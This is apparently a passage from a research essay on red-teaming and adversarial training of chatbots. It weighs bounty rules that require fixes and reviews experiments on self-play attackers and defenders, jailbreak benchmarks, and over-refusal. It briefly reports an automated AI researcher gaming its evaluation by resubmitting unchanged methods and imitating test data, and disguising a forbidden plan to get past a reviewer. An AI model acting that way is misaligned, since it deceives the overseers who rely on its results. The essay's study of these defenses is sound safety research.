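*A working fix is evidence that the fault is real.* An attacker who can make a failure disappear by changing one thing has probably understood its cause. Curl has received reports written by language models about functions that didn't exist, and a working patch for those would have been hard to produce. But someone other than the patch's author needs to run it, because an author who tries enough useless changes will probably find one that passes by luck.

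Chen and colleagues saw models exploit this kind of luck. Their monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. In other cases it had built training data that imitated the test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these became a reported fix, but the experiment had an independent evaluator and a monitor that read the code and reasoning, and a typical bounty hunter works without either.

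*A fix can remove duplicates*, as the 375 fixes in the programming contest show. But an overly broad fix can make separate flaws look like one, and a narrow fix can make one flaw look like several. If the company tells its chatbot to refuse any message that mentions pensioners, the novelist story will look like a new flaw. Ruef and colleagues note that builders could also write several narrow fixes instead of one general fix, for fear that the organizers would reject the general one.

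A narrow fix may overfit to the reported attack, which is what the developer wants to avoid. For example, the rule about pensioners might cut the success rate of the reported rewordings from 40% to zero, but that of other stories only from 40% to 38%. The gap would then be 38 points, and the chatbot would also have stopped helping real pensioners. Training the Go program KataGo against its first attacker was a similarly narrow fix, since a retrained attacker still won most of its games.

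*A fix saves the defender's time.* It does if it is usually right. Suppose a maintainer needs four hours to write a patch herself and one hour to check somebody else's. If a proposed patch is right with probability *p*, she spends on average

1 + 4(1 − *p*) hours,

so proposals save time only when more than a quarter of them are right. In DARPA's final, most systems' patches were right more than 75% of the time, which would halve her work. But only 31.7% of Theori's patches were right, and only 23.3% of those from the Fuzzing Brain team. At those rates she would save about a quarter of an hour or lose a few minutes. Both teams' low rates came mostly from bursts of bad submissions on a few projects. A bad patch can also do harm if she trusts it, like the change suggested to curl that would have introduced the flaw it described.

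The attacker's time also matters, because finding and fixing flaws take different skills. An expert on bank fraud, for example, might find excellent attacks on a chatbot but know nothing about training one. The evidence on how different the skills are is mixed. In the programming contest, teams that had also built a working program were significantly better at finding security bugs, though this is a correlation and doesn't show that attackers can build. In DARPA's challenge, however, the semifinal rule hurt good patchers who were less good at finding flaws.

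A rule that sends every attacker to the defenders for help with a fix could make attacks more predictable. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults that follow from its training, and become less creative. Developers also have less reason to demand fixes from outsiders if they can use automated researchers. Each copy of Claude in Chen and colleagues' experiments cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the small models, so five copies running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960.

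*Requiring a fix discourages attacks that no system could withstand.* An attacker who asks an agent for a refund amount from a missing file has to say what a better answer would be. The best answer is that the file is missing, and writing that down shows that the fault lies with a judge who gives credit only for a number. Even the weakest grade of constructive attack can do this, and it takes very little effort.

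A flaw with no known fix may still be fixable. The flaws that attackers can't repair probably include some of the most serious, since people tend to repair the easy ones first. One red-teamer told Ren and colleagues how his team broke into the back end of a weather-prediction product and paused its sensors. The defenders had no way to repair the flaw, and managers ordered the team to stop its attacks. A rule that every report must include a fix would have helped those managers justify ignoring the finding.

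### Requirement, bonus or independent retest

None of the software precedents requires a report to include a fix. The programming contest asked the builders to make repairs, DARPA paid extra for fixes, and Anthropic includes them in its reports when it can. A strict requirement is therefore the least tested version of the idea. The table compares it with two milder rules for the company's chatbot.

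| Rule | A serious fault that nobody can fix yet | A fix that stops only the reported attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reject reports without a fix | Probably stays unreported | The company accepts it |
| Pay for the fault, plus a bonus for a fix | The attacker earns the basic payment | The attacker also earns the bonus |
| Pay the bonus only after an independent retest | The attacker earns the basic payment | The attacker loses the bonus if the retest includes different attacks |

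If the company pays a bonus for a fix instead of requiring one, attackers can still report faults without fixes, but a very large bonus can draw them away from such faults. If the company pays $500 for a fault and $1,500 more for a fix, an attacker who needs ten hours for both earns $200 an hour. An attacker who spends 20 hours finding a deeper fault with no known fix earns $25 an hour. DARPA's points for faults and fixes had the same ratio of one to three. Paying more for more serious faults, with or without a fix, would reduce this problem.

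The retest addresses the problems of narrow fixes and of people grading their own fixes. DARPA had independent tests readily available because seven teams were attacking the same software. The company would need someone other than the attacker and the repair team to run new attacks and harmless requests before and after the change. If the original attack success rate was 40%, 100 new attacks would usually be enough to distinguish a fix that lowers it to 10% from one that lowers it to 30%. The tester would also have to keep those attacks secret and replace them periodically.

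Retesting every proposal is expensive, so the company could retest only the changes it intends to adopt. It could ask every attacker to suggest a better answer than the one the AI system gave, but still accept reports from those who can't think of one. Suggesting an answer takes a minute, and the request exposes impossible demands. A strict requirement makes the most sense for minor flaws in projects whose maintainers already have more reports than they can read. Some minor flaws would go unreported, but the maintainers might not have reached those reports anyway.

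## Whether limits prevent overfitting: the experiments

A limit can protect outsiders or spare maintainers some work without making the defender less likely to overfit. To find out whether it reduces overfitting, researchers have to train at least two defenders that differ only in that limit. To test a diversity reward, the company from the fraud example would train one copy of its chatbot against an attacker that earns the reward and another against an attacker that doesn't, keeping the number of attacks, the judge and the length of training the same. It would then test both copies on attacks from an outside source and on harmless requests.

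The harmless requests matter because, without them, a defense can look excellent by refusing almost everything. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested LLM-LAT, a method that trains a model against disturbances to its internal calculations. The method eliminated nearly all harmful answers, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, went from answering 92.4% of harmless test requests to answering 0.4%.

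Each version also needs several training runs. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the same training with three random seeds, the attack success rate on one held-out set had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. With that much variation, a difference of 10 points between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

Researchers designed few of the experiments below to test a limit on red teams, so most meet only part of this standard.

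### Stopping early

The best-known case for limiting training comes from image classifiers. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) describes how, after a certain point in adversarial training, a classifier keeps improving on attacked versions of its training pictures but gets worse on attacked versions of new ones. This is known as robust overfitting.

The remedy is early stopping, or saving copies of the classifier during training and keeping the one that does best on a set-aside group of attacked pictures. In one test on the CIFAR-10 photographs, early stopping cut the classifier's error rate on attacked test pictures from 31.1% to 28.4%. In the experiments, plain PGD training stopped at the right time did as well as the newer methods of the day.

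However, these classifiers had overfitted to their training pictures rather than to the attack used in training. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, they did worse on new pictures under a familiar attack. The early-stopping result is therefore weak evidence of whether a chatbot trained on the fraud-teacher story would resist the novelist story.

A later result suggests that overfitting comes from repeating the same material. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 20 million generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set. Without the extra images, the best classifiers appeared around the 86th or 88th of 400 passes. With them, the best one appeared at the end, so stopping early gained almost nothing, and short training runs left the classifier undertrained. If chatbots behave similarly, a developer should limit how often training repeats each attack and keep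 adding new ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues apply early stopping to a chatbot. They keep the version of the defender from when the attacker's success levels off, because they think further training would only risk fitting the defender to the attacker's few strategies. The precaution is reasonable, but they did not test it by comparing earlier and later versions on held-out attacks.

### More rounds of new attacks

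Kaushik and colleagues found that a single round of adversarial questions could make a model worse at ordinary ones. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) examined the effect of 20 rounds. Their model had to decide whether a sentence followed from a paragraph. For example, one paragraph about Michael Faraday implied that he had at least nine uncles and aunts.

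Three groups of online workers wrote sentences about the same ten paragraphs, with each group writing 550 per round. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written. Other workers checked the answers. The researchers then trained models on each group's sentences and tested them on nearly 1,000 questions that experts had written without trying to fool a model.

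For the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences gave the best results, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that attacks made poor training data. By the twentieth round, the model trained on attacks against the changing model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. The model trained on attacks against the unchanging model came in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. The model trained on attacks against the changing model did better than the one trained on ordinary sentences despite having less data, with 6,911 usable sentences compared with 7,684.

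Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety. The adversarial sentences did have more varied words and grammar, but no group differed only in variety. The test covered the same ten paragraphs as the training and used ordinary questions, not attacks. A second test mixed unused sentences from all three groups and gave the same ranking, but some of those sentences came from the workers who had written the training attacks. The study shows that more rounds can avoid the harm Kaushik and colleagues found, but not how well the model would resist a new attacker.

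Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, come closer to a fair test of attack volume. They trained language models to classify text, for instance as spam or ordinary e-mail, and varied the number of rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they used GCG to create 200 new attacks on the current model and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary text.

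On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. This accuracy is a reasonable check on over-refusal here, because a spam filter that blocked everything would misclassify every ordinary e-mail.

To see how far the protection extended beyond GCG's strings at the end of a message, the researchers tried three kinds of held-out attack:

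| Attack after GCG training | Result |
|---|---|
| BEAST, a weaker program that also adds text at the end | Models of every size resisted it better, and more rounds kept helping |
| GCG text inserted 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG text at the beginning | No model reliably gained protection, though the researchers ran this test only once |

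More rounds did not make the models worse against other attacks, although robust overfitting would suggest that they should. The extra training stopped helping when an attack was too different from the one used in training. The type of training attack also mattered. After training on random strings, which are much weaker attacks than GCG's strings, small models still failed against almost three-quarters of GCG attacks, and larger models gained even less.

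The same results are also relevant to scope limits. If a red team had been allowed to add text only at the end of a message, a filter trained on its attacks would still have been weak against text added at the beginning. Howe and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on attacks in all positions, so they can't show how much a wider scope would have helped.

They also found that, for a model of a given size, doubling the computing power spent on adversarial training did not force the attacker to double its own to keep succeeding 2% of the time. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models, and the researchers suggest that sufficiently large ones might reverse it, though this is an extrapolation, mostly from tests on classifiers.

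### Stronger attacks in training

A developer can also change the strength of the training attacks while keeping their number the same. Xhonneux and colleagues did this with Gemma, a small Google model, by allowing larger or smaller changes to the embeddings of its prompts. Training against larger changes made the model more resistant to GCG, an attack not used in training, but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At one extreme, the model was highly resistant but had no useful knowledge left.

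The attacks were necessary, since the same training without them gave the model no additional resistance. Training with single-step attacks worked about as well as training with ten-step attacks, though the model lost slightly more knowledge. Unlike the image classifiers, the model didn't collapse after one-step training, so the image classifier result doesn't automatically apply to language models.

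This experiment's weakness is its measure of usefulness. The researchers ran MMLU without the chat template, which is how earlier tests had missed R2D2's refusals. A version of Gemma could therefore have kept its MMLU score while refusing harmless requests, such as a request for a story.

### Learning from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (2024) tests a defense for companies that have seen only a few examples of each new jailbreak. It trains a guard, a separate model that screens requests before the chatbot answers them. The guard substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks, including kinds it had not trained on, and refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly.

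The method relies, however, on what the researchers call jailbreak proliferation, in which a model writes many more attacks similar to the few the company has seen. They credit proliferation with helping the defense work on new jailbreaks. Limiting the reports that reach a company's engineers therefore need not limit how many attacks they train on, although the extra attacks may all resemble the originals.

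Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, reuse old attacks more selectively. One model plays both attacker and defender, and attacks that beat the defender go into a pool for later practice. The priority of an attack is

(1 − *r*) + *c* · √(ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where *r* is the defender's latest score against it, *n* is the number of times it has been replayed and *N* is the size of the pool. The constant *c* sets how much to favor attacks that the defender has seldom practiced. Suppose the pool has 100 attacks and *c* is 0.5. A fraud-teacher prompt on which the defender scored 0.2, and which it has never replayed, has a priority of about 1.87. A prompt with a score of 0.4 and eight replays has a priority of 0.96. An attack leaves the pool once the defender scores well enough on it, so the method in effect gives each attack its own training budget.

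On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of PAIR fell from 80.4% to 2.4%, and that of DAN, a set of jailbreaks, fell from 92.4% to 1.3%. These figures combine the effects of replay and self-play, so we can't tell from them how much the replay rule contributed. All 5,000 training goals were harmful, and the defender got the maximum score for refusing, so the low success rates may partly reflect over-refusal.

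### AdvGRPO and its narrow attacker

The experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues is one of the most informative about rewards, because it measures harmless requests and includes several controlled comparisons. Their method, AdvGRPO, uses separate rewards, or channels, for different qualities. The attacker's main reward scores the defender's reply with the same formula as CoFiBreak, multiplying its relevance by its harm and detail. A second reward scores the attack itself:

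*f* · (*c* + *h*) / 200.

The judge rates from 0 to 10 how faithfully the attack pursues its goal (*f*), how well it follows the assigned strategy (*c*) and how coherent it is (*h*). A request for a fake bank e-mail with ratings of 9, 8 and 10 earns a reward of 0.81. A message about the history of banking with the same ratings for strategy and coherence, but a 1 for faithfulness, earns 0.09. An attacker that answers the harmful question itself instead of writing an attack gets no reward from the judge. Attackers that reason before they write can earn a third reward for short, relevant reasoning that commits to the attack, but the attackers used for co-training were trained without it.

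Adding the rewards directly would let one outweigh another. Suppose that within a group of attempts, the attack reward has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the prompt reward has one of 0.04. AdvGRPO gives the attack reward a weight of 1 and the prompt reward a weight of 0.5, so in a plain sum the prompt reward would have a twentieth of the attack reward's influence. The researchers therefore use a technique called GDPO, which divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. The prompt reward then has half the attack reward's influence, as intended.

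The attacker first trains alone, so that it is already good when co-training begins. The two models then take turns, with 10 training steps each. Half of the defender's practice requests are harmless, and its score on these is

*a* · *d* / 100,

where *a* is the relevance of its answer and *d* its level of detail, again from 0 to 10. A vague answer therefore scores poorly even if it isn't a refusal. The defender also scores zero if it answers an English request mostly or partly in another alphabet (above 30% of the letters), because it might otherwise escape the judge by switching languages.

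The next table gives the results for a Qwen2.5-7B defender, and for two other co-training methods, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. The first four columns show attack success rates. HarmBench and WildGuardTest contain a range of harmful prompts, WildJailbreak contains disguised ones, and DAN ("Do Anything Now") contains jailbreaks people have used in practice. The last two columns give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the defender answered.

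| Training | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.8% | 23.7% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 22.0% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 2.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
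| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 1.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

AdvGRPO's protection carried over to some benchmarks better than others. With the larger attacker, the attack success rate fell by 93% on WildGuardTest and by 75% on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but by only 39% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the smaller drop on DAN. In the samples they read, almost all the attacks were framed as research for a thriller or crime novel.

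The researchers measured both the narrowness of the attacks and the defender's weakness on DAN prompts, but it is a guess that the first caused the second. DAN prompts may be harder for this defender for another reason. Testing the guess would require training a second defender against a more varied attacker, which the researchers leave to future work.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the attacker's word choices unpredictable. One gave the attacker a bonus for unpredictability in the first few words of an attack. This made the attacks somewhat more varied, with documentaries and training courses appearing alongside the novels, but almost all still wrapped the harmful request in a fictional or professional story. The attacker's success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The other method changed almost nothing. The experiment shows that variety is hard to produce this way, but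 the researchers never trained a defender on attacks from either version, so they did not test whether more variety would help.

A larger attacker seems to make the defender harder to attack but more likely to refuse harmless requests. Replacing the 7B attacker with the 14B one lowered the success rate on every set of attacks, though the drop on DAN was less than two percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The defender also refused 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 4.4%. Each of these results comes from one run.

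In the ablation, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time and ran each version three times, for 300 steps per run. The figures below are averages.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% | 21.8% | 22.9% | 95.6% |
| Plain sum of rewards | 5.9% | 30.4% | 27.3% | 96.8% |
| Turns of one step instead of 10 | 6.0% | 22.9% | 28.2% | 96.3% |
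| No prior training for the attacker | 7.1% | 32.1% | 29.4% | 96.9% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that separate scaling and a well-trained attacker are especially important. The averages support this, but the runs varied a lot. Without the attacker's prior training, success on WildJailbreak was 10.3 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 10 points. On HarmBench the difference was about two standard errors, which is still weak evidence from three runs. None of the changes corresponds to a diversity reward, a cap on the number of attacks or a narrower scope.

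All four sets of attacks are also fixed. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses they tested by adapting their attacks, so a low attack success rate on fixed prompts is only a first check.

### Self-RedTeam and an attacker that adapts

Liu and colleagues propose Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and it wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. The attacker and defender both reason privately before they write.

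The most useful comparison is with a defender trained on fixed attacks, since the two setups differ in little besides whether the attacker adapts. The researchers also ran both versions with extra training on ordinary conversations, because without it the models' conversation quality dropped sharply. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
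|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Fixed attacks and conversations | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Self-play and conversations | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Training against an adapting attacker clearly helped on WildJailbreak. The defender trained on fixed attacks scored almost perfectly on those attacks during training, so its 51.4% on WildJailbreak is a sign of overfitting. On DAN, the advantage disappeared once both versions had trained on conversations. Self-play also used about 50% more training examples, so some of its advantage may come from the extra examples. WildJailbreak isn't a fully independent test either, because Liu and colleagues took their starting requests from another part of the same collection.

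Liu and colleagues also tested their models against attackers that adapt. For the 14B model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. They take these results as a sign that self-play teaches general defenses. But they compared the self-play model with the original model, not with the one trained on fixed attacks, so the results can't show whether training against an adapting attacker caused the improvement.

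Their attackers were more varied than those trained against an unchanging defender. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks against the unchanging defender, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. Tava, however, found that training the defender only delayed the loss of variety. The two experiments used different training methods and attackers, so neither result establishes whether co-training generally keeps attacks varied.

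One variant gives mixed evidence on whether varied attacks help the defender. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of any version the researchers charted. The 14B defender in this variant did worse on DAN (8.2% instead of 4.0%) and WildJailbreak (30.8% instead of 27.2%), but better on HarmBench's disguised attacks (3.1% instead of 4.6%). The comparison is rough because removing the reasoning also changed how the defender answered.

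Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for letting both sides adapt. Suppose a reward model scores each reply from −1 to 1, with 0 for a plain refusal, and the attacker tries to lower the score while the defender tries to raise it. If they reach an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone. The defender can always refuse, so its average score must be at least 0. If any prompt got a reply scoring below 0, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so this wouldn't be an equilibrium. Every reply must therefore score at least 0, which counts as safe.

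The argument holds only for safety as the reward model judges it, and only at an equilibrium. Given X-Teaming's 66%, the trained model was probably far from equilibrium. The Go programs that remained beatable after nine rounds of co-training are another reason for caution.

### AdvGame and the choice of reward

AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, does not use a zero-sum reward. Under that reward, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, so it can win by making the defender write gibberish instead of a helpful answer or a proper refusal. The researchers argue that this makes the attacker's job too easy and leaves the defender poorly prepared.

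They instead give each side a specific aim. When the original request is harmful, the attacker wants a helpful answer and the defender wants to deflect the request with safe, related information. When the request is harmless, the aims are reversed. Gibberish achieves neither aim. An attack that changes the meaning of the original request always loses to one that keeps it. The judge also picks the better of two replies instead of scoring each one, because models compare answers more reliably than they grade them.

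AdvGame had the lowest attack success rates of the three methods on WildJailbreak and DAN. Its reward may not be the only reason, because it also uses a different training algorithm and a different kind of judge from AdvGRPO. Some of its resistance may come from refusing more requests in general, since it refused 18.8% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 4.4% before training. But it did better than AdvGRPO with the 14B attacker on the harmless WildJailbreak requests, and no single ranking of the methods holds across all the measures.

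Comparisons between papers are unreliable even when the model and test have the same names. The AdvGame paper gives Self-RedTeam a success rate of 36.6% on DAN and an XSTest score of 82.8%, and Bullwinkel and colleagues reuse those figures. Liu and colleagues report 22.2% and 96.0% for their own version of the same model. The two sources may have tested different versions or used different settings. Both put DAN's success rate against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at about 39%, but *Be Your Own Red Teamer* reports 92.4%. Differences this large could easily reverse a ranking, so comparisons within one paper deserve more weight.

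### Proposed fixes

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of defenders trained with and without a rule that every attack must include a proposed fix. The ARES experiments, which paired attacks with safe replies, did not test the replies separately.

A fair test would need three defenders, because the rule both discards attacks that nobody can fix and adds better answers to the training material. One defender could train on all kinds of attacks, another only on attacks that came with a fix but without using the fixes, and the third on those same attacks with the fixes. Each should train on the same number of attacks. Comparing the first two would show how much discarding attacks weakens the defender, and comparing the last two would show how much the better answers help. The held-out attacks would have to include some with no known fix, or the test would not measure the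 rule's main drawback.

### Results by limit

The following table lists what the researchers measured and leaves out their explanations.

| Limit | Study | What varied | Result on held-out attacks | Result on harmless requests or ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume: length of training | *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* | When training stopped | Familiar attack on new pictures only: errors fell from 31.1% to 28.4% | Image classifier, so no requests |
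| Volume: rounds of human attacks | Wallace and colleagues | Number of rounds, and whether workers faced no model, a fixed one or a changing one | Changing model best after 20 rounds, on a mix that included the same attackers | 26% fewer errors on ordinary questions than after non-adversarial training |
| Volume: few observed attacks | *Rapid Response* | Guard trained on a few examples of each jailbreak | Success fell substantially | Refusals rose modestly |
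| Volume: rounds of automated attacks, with some evidence on scope | Howe and colleagues | Number of rounds | Carried over to BEAST, partly to text inserted near the end, not reliably to text at the beginning | Accuracy on ordinary text usually held steady or rose |
| Volume: strength of attacks | Xhonneux and colleagues | Size of the changes to embeddings | Larger changes gave more resistance to GCG | General knowledge fell |
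| Rewards: how to combine them | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Separate scaling or a plain sum | DAN: 22.9% with scaling, 27.3% without, within chance | XSTest: 95.6% and 96.8% answered |
| Rewards: bonus for unpredictable wording | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Bonus or none | No defender trained on these attacks | No defender trained on these attacks |
| Rewards: adapting attacker | Liu and colleagues | Fixed attacks or self-play, both with conversations | WildJailbreak: 50.5% and 37.2%; DAN: 10.4% and 10.6% | WildJailbreak: 98.8% and 96.9% answered |
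| Proposed fixes | No controlled study known | | | |
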